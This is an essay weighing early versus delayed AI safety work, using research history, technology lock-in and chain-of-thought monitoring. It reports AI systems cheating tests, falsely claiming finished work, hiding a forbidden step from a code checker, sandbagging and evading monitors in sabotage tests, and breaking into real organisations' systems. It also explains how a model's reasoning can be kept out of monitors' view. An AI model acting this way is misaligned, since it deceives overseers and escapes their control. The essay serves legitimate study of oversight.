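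Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for each ratio from a few researchers at the institute, counting AI within twenty years as early. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3 in favour of the early scenario. But the product ranges from about 0.12 with the lowest guesses to about 150 with the highest. He also tried a second model, in which extra work attracts further work, as in Ord's argument about growth, and it favoured the late scenario by about 1.5 to 1. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and hesitated to take either result at face value.

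Neither result supports waiting, because both models compare one kind of work done now with another. But they can't refute LeCun, who doubts that work done now is useful at all. If its usefulness is zero for both dates, the formula divides zero by zero. To find out whether work done now is useful, we have to look at what became of earlier work.

### What became of the early research

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways a learning machine could go wrong. One was reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its own vision instead of tidying the room. Norbert Wiener's war-game computer, which wins according to a badly chosen rule, has a similar fault.

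The paper appeared years before there were useful chatbots or coding assistants, and although the kind of machine has changed completely since then, its description fits these newer systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' published figures. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The rates would be lower on ordinary tasks, because models can often complete those without cheating.

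Reward hacking has not been solved. This year Anthropic reviewed incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and it noted that reducing reward hacking in training was getting harder. A sceptic can add, probably correctly, that developers would have noticed models cheating even if no one had written about it in 2016, which limits how much credit the paper deserves.

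Learning from human preferences is a better example of early work that proved useful. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train a machine towards a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict the person's choices, and the machine trains to get high scores from that program. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

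Five years later OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size, and OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT. The transformer, the design behind these models, first appeared in a paper published in the same month as the backflip. Christiano and his colleagues had therefore developed a method for steering a machine before they knew its design, which LeCun's comparison suggests people can't do.

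Their success had limits. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. Developers still face this problem, because training on human approval rewards whatever looks right. The method also turned language models into popular products, which brought more money into the race to build stronger ones. And because it came only five years before its main use, it is weak evidence that such work would keep its value for forty.

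MIRI's early mathematical work has been less applicable to current AI systems. Its researchers imagined a machine that acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and asked how such a machine could trust a successor that reasons in the same way. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies roughly that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the machine can't show that its successor's proofs are reliable. MIRI looked for ways around this, but language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems, and developers have found little direct use for the work.

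In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities in 2023 towards policy and public communication because it had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It would continue some technical research. It also called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better.

A sceptic could read this history as an example of Ord's nearsighted researcher, since MIRI worked for years on a machine that nobody built. MIRI itself says the problem needs more time than is left, which is an argument for having started sooner. Both could be right, because a group can start too late to solve the whole problem and still choose the wrong part to work on first.

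One of MIRI's ideas that did last was "corrigibility", the property of a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI researchers and the philosopher Stuart Armstrong published a paper on it in 2015. They did not find a way to build such a machine, but their question led to the off-switch game and to the recent tests of whether models resist shutdown.

In these few cases, the ideas that lasted either described a fault that many kinds of machine could have or came with an experiment on a working machine. Ideas that depended on one guess about how a future AI would reason did worse. This suggests that LeCun is right about detailed safety designs but wrong about early work in general.

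### Earlier attempts to act early

People have also tried to act early on other technologies. Leo Szilard assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, after the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in America and France to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published that spring. In April, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

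Secrecy worked better once the journals cooperated. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists had made a mistake in their own measurement, so they relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Szilard had seen the danger years before anyone could build a bomb, but he had little influence until other physicists saw it too.

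In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as experiments continued without any known harm.

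Asilomar may have been a sensible precaution or an expensive false alarm. The good safety record since then doesn't settle which, because we would expect it whether the rules worked or the danger never existed. The conference also set aside biological weapons, a harder problem. Either way, Asilomar helps LeCun's critics less than they might hope, because it was closer to regulating aeroplanes in 1910 than to regulating jets in 1925. Berg's laboratory had joined DNA from different sources by 1972, so the biologists were regulating something they could already do.

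Wiener's campaign on unemployment is the best precedent for LeCun's argument. After the Second World War, Wiener predicted that automation would cause a depression that would make the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and he contacted union leaders to warn them. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that he failed to convince them the matter was serious. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, which began in the 1960s. But unemployment was around 7 percent in later decades, compared with around 6 percent when Wiener gave his warning and 20 percent in the Great Depression. The essay concludes that his prediction looks naive and that he should have paid more attention to economics.

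Readers of the essay disputed this. One pointed out that Wiener was writing about machines that could replace the average person's *mental* work, which had not yet happened, and that he seemed to have given no date. If so, the prediction could still prove correct. Wiener's campaign still failed. The union leaders had few ways to deal with so large a question, and his warning gave them no deadline. He was also acting alone, without the institutions that Ord would have told him to build first.

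In his 1960 article, Wiener wrote about the difference in time scale that makes such warnings hard to act on. He wrote that a scientist works within a process so long that he can see only a small part of it. He argued that people should use their full imagination to work out where new powers may lead, and shouldn't assume that using those powers faster is always better. He did not conclude that they should wait until they could see more.

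### Leaving the work to machines

The best recent evidence for waiting is that AI may soon do much of the safety research itself. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already help build their successors could also help align them. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten common faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

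For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about half an hour of training for each attempt. They saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or train the small model to imitate Claude. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the small model's result before training and a perfect result.

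For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150 an hour. At those rates, five copies of Claude working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one person earns in eight hours. (This leaves out the cost of the computers that trained the small models.)

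The comparison favored Claude because the human researchers could not see how their ideas scored and then improve them. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent on average. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

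Even with these reservations, the experiment supports Ord's point about nearsightedness. Money saved in 2016 and spent on these faults in 2026 would probably have bought far more progress. Claude also did no better starting from a human researcher's idea than choosing its own direction.

But the automated researchers began with papers that people had already published, and 98 percent of their methods against flattery used a single published technique. People had also built many of the tests that showed whether a method worked. If everyone had waited, Claude would have had less to read and fewer ways to tell whether it had succeeded. The human researchers also found cheating, known as reward hacking, in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs of this alignment work. Some copies of Claude resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that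 checked their code.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had argued in May that the most important parts of alignment research are much harder to check. Nobody can safely release a superintelligent machine to see whether it does harm. Researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far it applies to a superintelligent machine. Human judgement is unreliable on such questions. If developers train automated researchers to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will be the ones that reviewers miss.

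Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they always fail on the same models, all five will miss it in one case out of five. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so their mistakes are likely to coincide, and many agreeing studies from them could make people much too confident.

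This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make errors and share biases. Chen and colleagues don't dispute the argument, and cite it as a reason for choosing faults that existing tests can measure. Together, the two papers suggest that people can leave more of the well-measured problems until later but should work now on the ones that nobody knows how to measure. Those still include some dangerous faults. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it found after its models broke into real systems.

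Handing the research to machines also takes preparation. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to check the next, so the whole chain depends on the first generation not secretly working against its makers. People have to establish that themselves, using methods they develop before the handover.

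## Why early design choices can be hard to undo

Changing a technology is usually harder once people have built on it, which is why Ord wanted "course setting" done early. The case for waiting depends on postponed work being about as easy to do later as it is now, which is true of only some work.

The British scholar David Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control". He argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (*The Pacing Problem*, 2018). Yann LeCun's comparison with jet airliners is about the early lack of knowledge, since nobody in 1925 knew enough to make them safe. People who worry about AI stress the difficulty of making changes later.

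*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives two reasons why control fails when it comes late. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and some groups develop an interest in keeping it. For example, a city that has spread into suburbs can't easily ban cars, and homeowners, garages and car makers would fight a ban. Norbert Wiener warned about badly chosen purposes in machines too fast to interrupt, but Collingridge's dilemma applies even to slow machines if enough people depend on them.

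*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that this is a true dilemma. Knowledge and the difficulty of change both grow gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and change is still feasible. How long that period lasts depends on how fast the technology becomes entrenched, a process economists have a simple model of.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

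Path dependence means that early events or choices limit which options remain practical later. Lock-in occurs when an early choice is so hard to abandon that it persists even if a better one exists. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge becomes more useful to each railway as more connecting lines adopt it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how chance can lock in an early choice. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive before there is any rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose freely until one side happens to get ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and then everyone else has a good reason to join it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side, and it need not be the better one.

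In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose at once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. For a person who prefers B, the payoffs are:

payoff from A = *a* + *s* × (number who have already chosen A)

payoff from B = *b* + *s* × (number who have already chosen B)

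Here *a* and *b* are what the technologies are worth to this person before anyone else has adopted them, so *b* is larger than *a*. The number *s* is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This person chooses A when the first payoff is larger than the second. Rearranging, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* does, gives the lead at which that happens:

A's lead over B > (*b* − *a*) ÷ *s*

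Suppose someone values design B at 10 and design A at 7, and each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.4 to its value. This person will choose A only if it leads by more than 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 adopters. Once A is eight adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, which widens the lead, so nobody chooses B again.

If the people who prefer A have the mirror image of these payoffs, B wins in the same way once it is eight ahead. Until either A or B is eight ahead, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, and A's chance of winning is (A's lead + 8) ÷ 16, where the lead is negative if B is ahead.

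| A's lead over B | How much more A is worth than B to a person who prefers B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1.4 | 75% |
| 7 | −0.2 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 28 | 8.2 | 100% |
| 108 | 40.2 | 100% |

When two technologies, A and B, start level, it takes 64 adopters on average for one to win. A head start of four adopters raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. When A's lead has just reached eight, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.2 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 40, four times what B was worth at the start to someone who prefers it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, therefore concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change such an outcome.

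The technology that wins can be worse than the one that loses, if the loser would have improved faster as more people adopted it. Suppose that everyone has the same tastes, that technology A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and that technology B is worth 7 plus 0.4 for each. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The fifty-first person gets 15 from A but would have got 27 from B if the first fifty had chosen it. Nobody made a mistake, because each person chose the better option available at the time.

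Lock-in makes change hard but not always impossible, and the model leaves out some ways of escaping it. Nobody in the model can wait, and nobody owns a technology, so no company can sell B at a loss until it catches up. The model also has no government that could move everyone at once, as Sweden's did in September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to the right after parliament had allowed four years to prepare.

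### Dates, email and reactors

In the 1960s programmers commonly stored years as two digits because memory was expensive and a punched card had only 80 columns. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs and been proud of the space he saved. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned in print in 1971 that two-digit years would cause trouble in 2000. But new programs had to read old files, so programmers kept using the old format, and each new program made it harder to abandon. In November 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that fixing the problem would cost the United States about $100 billion.

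The Y2K repairs worked, and very little failed on 1 January 2000. Countries that had spent much less also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted. The early programmers may even have been right to save space, given what memory cost. Still, fixing the fault was enormously expensive, even though it was easy to understand and had a known deadline. A hidden fault with no known deadline would be harder to repair.

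The internet's designers built it for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another. Under the 1982 standard for sending email, a sender could give any return address, and nothing checked it. Engineers later invented ways to check senders, but a company that rejected all unchecked mail would have lost a lot of legitimate mail, so for years few did. Google and Yahoo began to require such checks from bulk senders only in February 2024, 42 years after the standard. The original design's openness may have helped the internet spread, and a stricter network might never have caught on. But that openness also allowed fraud, which still harms people.

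Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for its submarines and developed it heavily. When a market for civilian reactors appeared, light water had a large head start, and it was entrenched before its competitors were ready. In the table's terms, the Navy gave A a lead of several adopters before anyone else arrived.

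However, this was too large to count as one of Arthur's small events. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the Second World War, and that an average of about 40 percent of the commission's research went to power reactors. The government also limited how much reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. By the department's very uncertain estimate, this protection was worth at least as much as the commission's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972.

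Cowan says that engineers consider light water inferior to other designs, which is hard to test because nobody developed the others on the same scale. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors much longer than most countries and gained little from it. It ordered Dungeness B, the first station of its second generation, in 1965, and the station did not produce power until 1983. Perhaps gas cooling was the worse technology, or perhaps engineers had less experience with it than with light water. Arthur's model cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, which is a weakness of many accounts of lock-in.

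### The quarrel over the typewriter

The most famous of these stories is about the QWERTY keyboard. In IIASA's version, QWERTY dominates the market even though it is not the most efficient or practical layout. New typists learn it because the machines have it, and manufacturers build it because typists know it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, the US Navy tested it with fourteen typists in 1944. *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that their speed rose by as much as 75 percent after retraining.

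*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. It showed that the Navy had measured its two groups of typists differently. The Navy compared the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but compared the QWERTY group's averages over the first four days and the last four. If a typist improves steadily from 30 words a minute on the first day to 39 on the tenth, the first method shows a gain of 9 words a minute and the second a gain of only 6. The keyboard's inventor, August Dvorak, was a naval officer and an expert on such studies, and was not a neutral party. In 1956 the US General Services Administration ran its own test and found QWERTY at least as efficient.

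Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when a better technology exists, somebody usually stands to profit from getting people to adopt it. Dvorak's supporters claimed that retraining would pay for itself within about ten days of work. If so, any employer with a room full of typists could have made money by switching, and it is hard to believe they all missed the chance.

QWERTY persisted through electric typewriters, computers and telephones, whether or not it was the best layout. "The Fable of the Keys" disproves, or at least removes the support for, the claim that this persistence did serious harm. Anyone who applies the idea of lock-in to AI therefore has to show both that an early choice will last and that it is a bad one.

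The argument about profit is also weaker for safety than for typing. An employer pays for its own slow typists, so it has a reason to look for faster keyboards. An AI company that makes its models cheaper but harder to oversee keeps the savings, while other people may bear much of the damage. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which did not choose the agents' design.

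### Choices that AI developers are making now

The clearest case in AI is the release of a model's weights, the connection strengths set during training. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can repair the model or switch it off. Once it publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, the company could ask websites to take them down but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. That October, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research reported removing the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

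A published AI model can't be recalled, even if nobody depends on it, so Arthur's model isn't needed to explain why publication is permanent. It is less certain that publication is harmful. Outsiders need published models for their own safety research, and an old model becomes less dangerous as defences improve. But a developer who discovers a serious danger only after publication can't withdraw the model.

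Another choice affects whether people can read a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that today's reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second program can read this text and flag signs of misbehavior, such as the phrase "Let's hack", which models have sometimes written before cheating.

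The text is useful because the models need it to solve hard problems. In the transformers behind language models, information passes through the layers in one direction and comes out as a word or part of a word. A long calculation that has to return to an earlier layer must therefore pass through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two large numbers. The text is normally readable because the models first learned to write from text written by people.

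Korbak and colleagues listed several ways that developers could lose this advantage. If they greatly scale up training that rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English. If they reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and a penalty for length may have a similar effect. They could also adopt a new architecture that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

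That warning had about forty authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In March 2026 OpenAI tested how well models could control their own chains of thought, found they did it badly, and called this good news for monitoring. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

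Astra's design includes recurrent depth, or looping, in which some layers process the same information more than once before the model writes anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 and need less memory. In an independent test it cites, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20 percent of the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

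Pachocki replied that the looping is modest, and that the number of steps Astra takes before each piece of text is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may therefore be safer overall, though such a finding is harder to trust when a model reveals less of its reasoning.

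*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were more worried about the precedent Astra sets than about the model itself. Studies suggest that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing, and business customers have been complaining about their AI bills. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Much as in Arthur's mechanism, if competitors adopt looping and engineers tune their software to it, a company that returns to readable reasoning will have to charge more than its rivals. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) argues more generally that no company wants to be the first to hold back for the sake of safety.

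Other evidence suggests that developers have less choice about the loss, or that it is less permanent, than this account implies. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also need less written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, so some of the loss comes with progress. Developers can still choose how much to accept. Inc. Russia notes that a smaller model that writes more can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, but it uses more computing.

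In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against lock-in. They retrained three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, rewarding reasoning that revealed more about the final output. This restored most or all of what the models had lost. If it works as well on leading models, companies can repair damage from training fairly cheaply. It may not help with an architecture that removes the need to write out reasoning, because a model can't reveal much in text it hardly uses.

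Dependence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could become the most ordinary form of lock-in. Suppose an insurer lets agents handle its claims. In the first month, it can switch them off and hand the work back to its staff. Three years later, those staff have left, and switching off the agents would stop claims from being paid. The company would then have a strong reason to explain away or put up with a fault in the agents.

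There is little direct evidence on businesses yet, but consumers have shown how quickly people can become attached to an AI model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Their attachment delayed the change by six months, until OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o the following February. A company that runs an agent for thousands of businesses can also sometimes fix it for all of them overnight, which nobody could do with two-digit dates.

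### When the methods change, and when the rules are wrong

Lock-in matters less if the technology keeps being replaced. AI researchers have changed their basic methods several times, and safeguards for the old methods often became irrelevant. Nobody in 2016 could have decided to protect readable reasoning, because the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. A bad architecture may also be replaced before long.

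Recent figures show how quickly a sensible rule can stop working. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text before later training, and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that perplexity had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning, and a perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a rule that ignored perplexity would now be wrong too.

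Early rules can also last longer than they should. In 1865 the British Parliament limited road locomotives to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. Legislators had heavy steam engines in mind. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878, but the speed limit still applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s until a new act raised it in 1896. Korbak and colleagues see a similar danger in their own proposal, because a firm promise never to interfere with a model's chain of thought would rule out supervising its reasoning directly, which might greatly improve its behaviour.

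These are good objections to detailed early rules, and Collingridge would have agreed with much of them. He did not think people could escape his dilemma by predicting better. He advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse or correct if they turn out to be wrong.

Whether a flexible design is the better choice depends on how likely a serious fault is. Suppose one design is worth 100, but repairing a serious fault would subtract 200 from that value. A more flexible design is worth only 95, but repairing the fault would subtract only 10. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the first design is worth 100 − 200*p* on average and the second is worth 95 − 10*p*. The flexible design is better whenever *p* is above 5 ÷ 190, or about 2.6 percent. A sceptic who is confident that the chance is lower should choose the first design, but someone who says nobody can know the chance has a reason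 to choose the flexible one.

Waiting to regulate also keeps options open, but only for legislators. Meanwhile, developers keep choosing architectures and publishing weights, and their customers keep reorganising their work. In the formula at the start, lock-in raises *r*, the share of the risk that people remove by starting now, because some of what they could easily prevent today will be hard or impossible to correct later. The increase depends on the choice, and is large for published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous but may be close to zero for the damage that Anwar and colleagues repaired.

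Institutions can outlast the machines they were created for. British air-crash investigators started with biplanes and were later able to investigate jet crashes. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Those questions will still make sense if the next model does not write down its reasoning.

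But these agreements could also set a lasting pattern that is partly bad. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. If other companies copy these agreements, assessors may find it hard to get employee-level access later.

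## The claim that there will be warning and time to react

At a conference in Stockholm in 2016, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt about Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's fears about AI. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, Schmidt pointed out that neither man was a computer scientist and asked, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He imagined an AI moving from one computer to the next while people raced to switch them off, until they reached the last one and couldn't, and said, "It's a movie."

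In 2016 Schmidt had predicted that people would react, but by December 2024 he was advising them to make sure they could. Fortune (2024) reports that he told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". When the interviewer asked whether such a system could resist, he answered that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", according to Futurism's *The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions*.

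Waiting for a warning works only if the danger becomes visible early enough, people recognise it, and they then do enough about it in time. If each of these is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, waiting works about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each would have to be about 98 percent likely for waiting to work 95 percent of the time.

### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who had surveyed AI Fellows and concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, published a list of "canaries" for AI in MIT Technology Review. The name refers to the birds coal miners took underground because poisonous gas overcame them before it overcame people. Etzioni's canaries were four achievements that would show human-level AI was on its way. Until one of them happened, he wrote, Andrew Ng was right to compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation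 on Mars. He expected people to have "ample time" after the first one to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints the article in full with a critic's objections.

One of Etzioni's four canaries was an AI that could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. He had told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa had no answer. ChatGPT could hold such a dialogue by the end of 2022.

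His trophy question was based on the Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader needs everyday knowledge to work out what a word like "it" refers to. In 2019, researchers at Etzioni's own institute trained a model that solved 90 percent of the original schemas, though they suspected it was using accidental clues in the wording. So when he described this warning sign, people could already have disputed whether it had appeared.

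Self-driving cars were another. Etzioni said they would count only when they drove as well as people. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the company's published data show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. But the taxis operate only in areas Waymo has prepared for, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck. They have met his standard in some places, but not everywhere people drive.

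Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. In a Google study that Nature published in 2025, a chatbot and human doctors held text consultations with actors playing patients, and specialists rated the chatbot higher on most measures. The chatbot did a large part of what Etzioni described, but treating sick people is harder than exchanging messages with actors, and no AI yet does a doctor's whole job.

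The remaining warning sign was a machine that formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does when they decide to learn to drive and practise parking. Anthropic's automated researchers have made some progress towards this, but people chose which faults they worked on.

By late 2026, one of the four warning signs that Etzioni called canaries has appeared, and it is unclear whether the other three have. By the rule in his own article, work on off-switches should have started when the first one appeared, but his advice did not change. In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite way of describing talk of existential risk.

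The critic's deeper objection was that Etzioni chose these achievements because they would mean human-level AI was close, so he could not also assume they would leave ample time to react. The critic said that waiting for them was like refusing to fund a public health agency until a local outbreak begins to spread.

A better list of warning signs might help. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes asking experts which advances depend on which others and mapping their answers. An advance that many others depend on is a better warning sign, or "canary", than one that is merely impressive. This method would give people a reason to trust a sign before it appears, but someone would still have to decide how to respond when it appeared.

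### The checkpoints in Noema

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could in theory cause human extinction. But they argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, and would have to pass several "natural checkpoints" before it could do without human help. They conclude that "we will know in advance" if the danger is becoming more credible.

The most demanding checkpoint is a fully automated economy, in which machines run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. No economy is anywhere near this, and robotics still lags well behind software, as Richards and colleagues expected.

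Another checkpoint is governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. If that happens, they write, everyone should be ringing alarm bells. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Russia says it has tested Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Whether Poseidon meets the checkpoint depends on whether "autonomous" means that a weapon steers itself or that it decides to attack.

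The third is the expansion of AI's own infrastructure. Richards and colleagues call this a checkpoint under human control because "data centers do not build themselves". People do still control it, and they have used that control to build data centres as fast as they can get power and chips. A checkpoint is useful only if somebody has both the authority and a reason to stop there. The article gives no threshold of construction at which its advice would change, so nobody can say that the builders have ignored one.

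### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw only calm faces.

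A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that the signs of approaching AGI would always be like smoke, in that people could argue about each one and none would make it socially safe to act.

One of his reasons was that even the people closest to an invention often can't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran the first one in 1942. When experts can't see how to do something, it feels the same to them whether it is two years away or fifty.

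The first achievements are also likely to be easier than they looked. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was evidence of progress in AI, but it also showed that a computer can play excellent chess with very little general intelligence. For the same reason, when AI reaches one of the milestones Etzioni calls canaries, people can dismiss it as a warning sign, and sometimes they will be right.

At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions, one of which was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. That forecast seems to have only just held, since the model that scored 90 percent appeared in 2019.

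Yudkowsky's examples all come from technologies that arrived sooner than experts expected, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. He is also too pessimistic about institutions. By his "law of continued failure", an organisation careless enough to ignore an obvious danger will not become competent after the next shock. But aviation engineers did learn from the Comet crashes. He could answer that aviation was able to survive its accidents.

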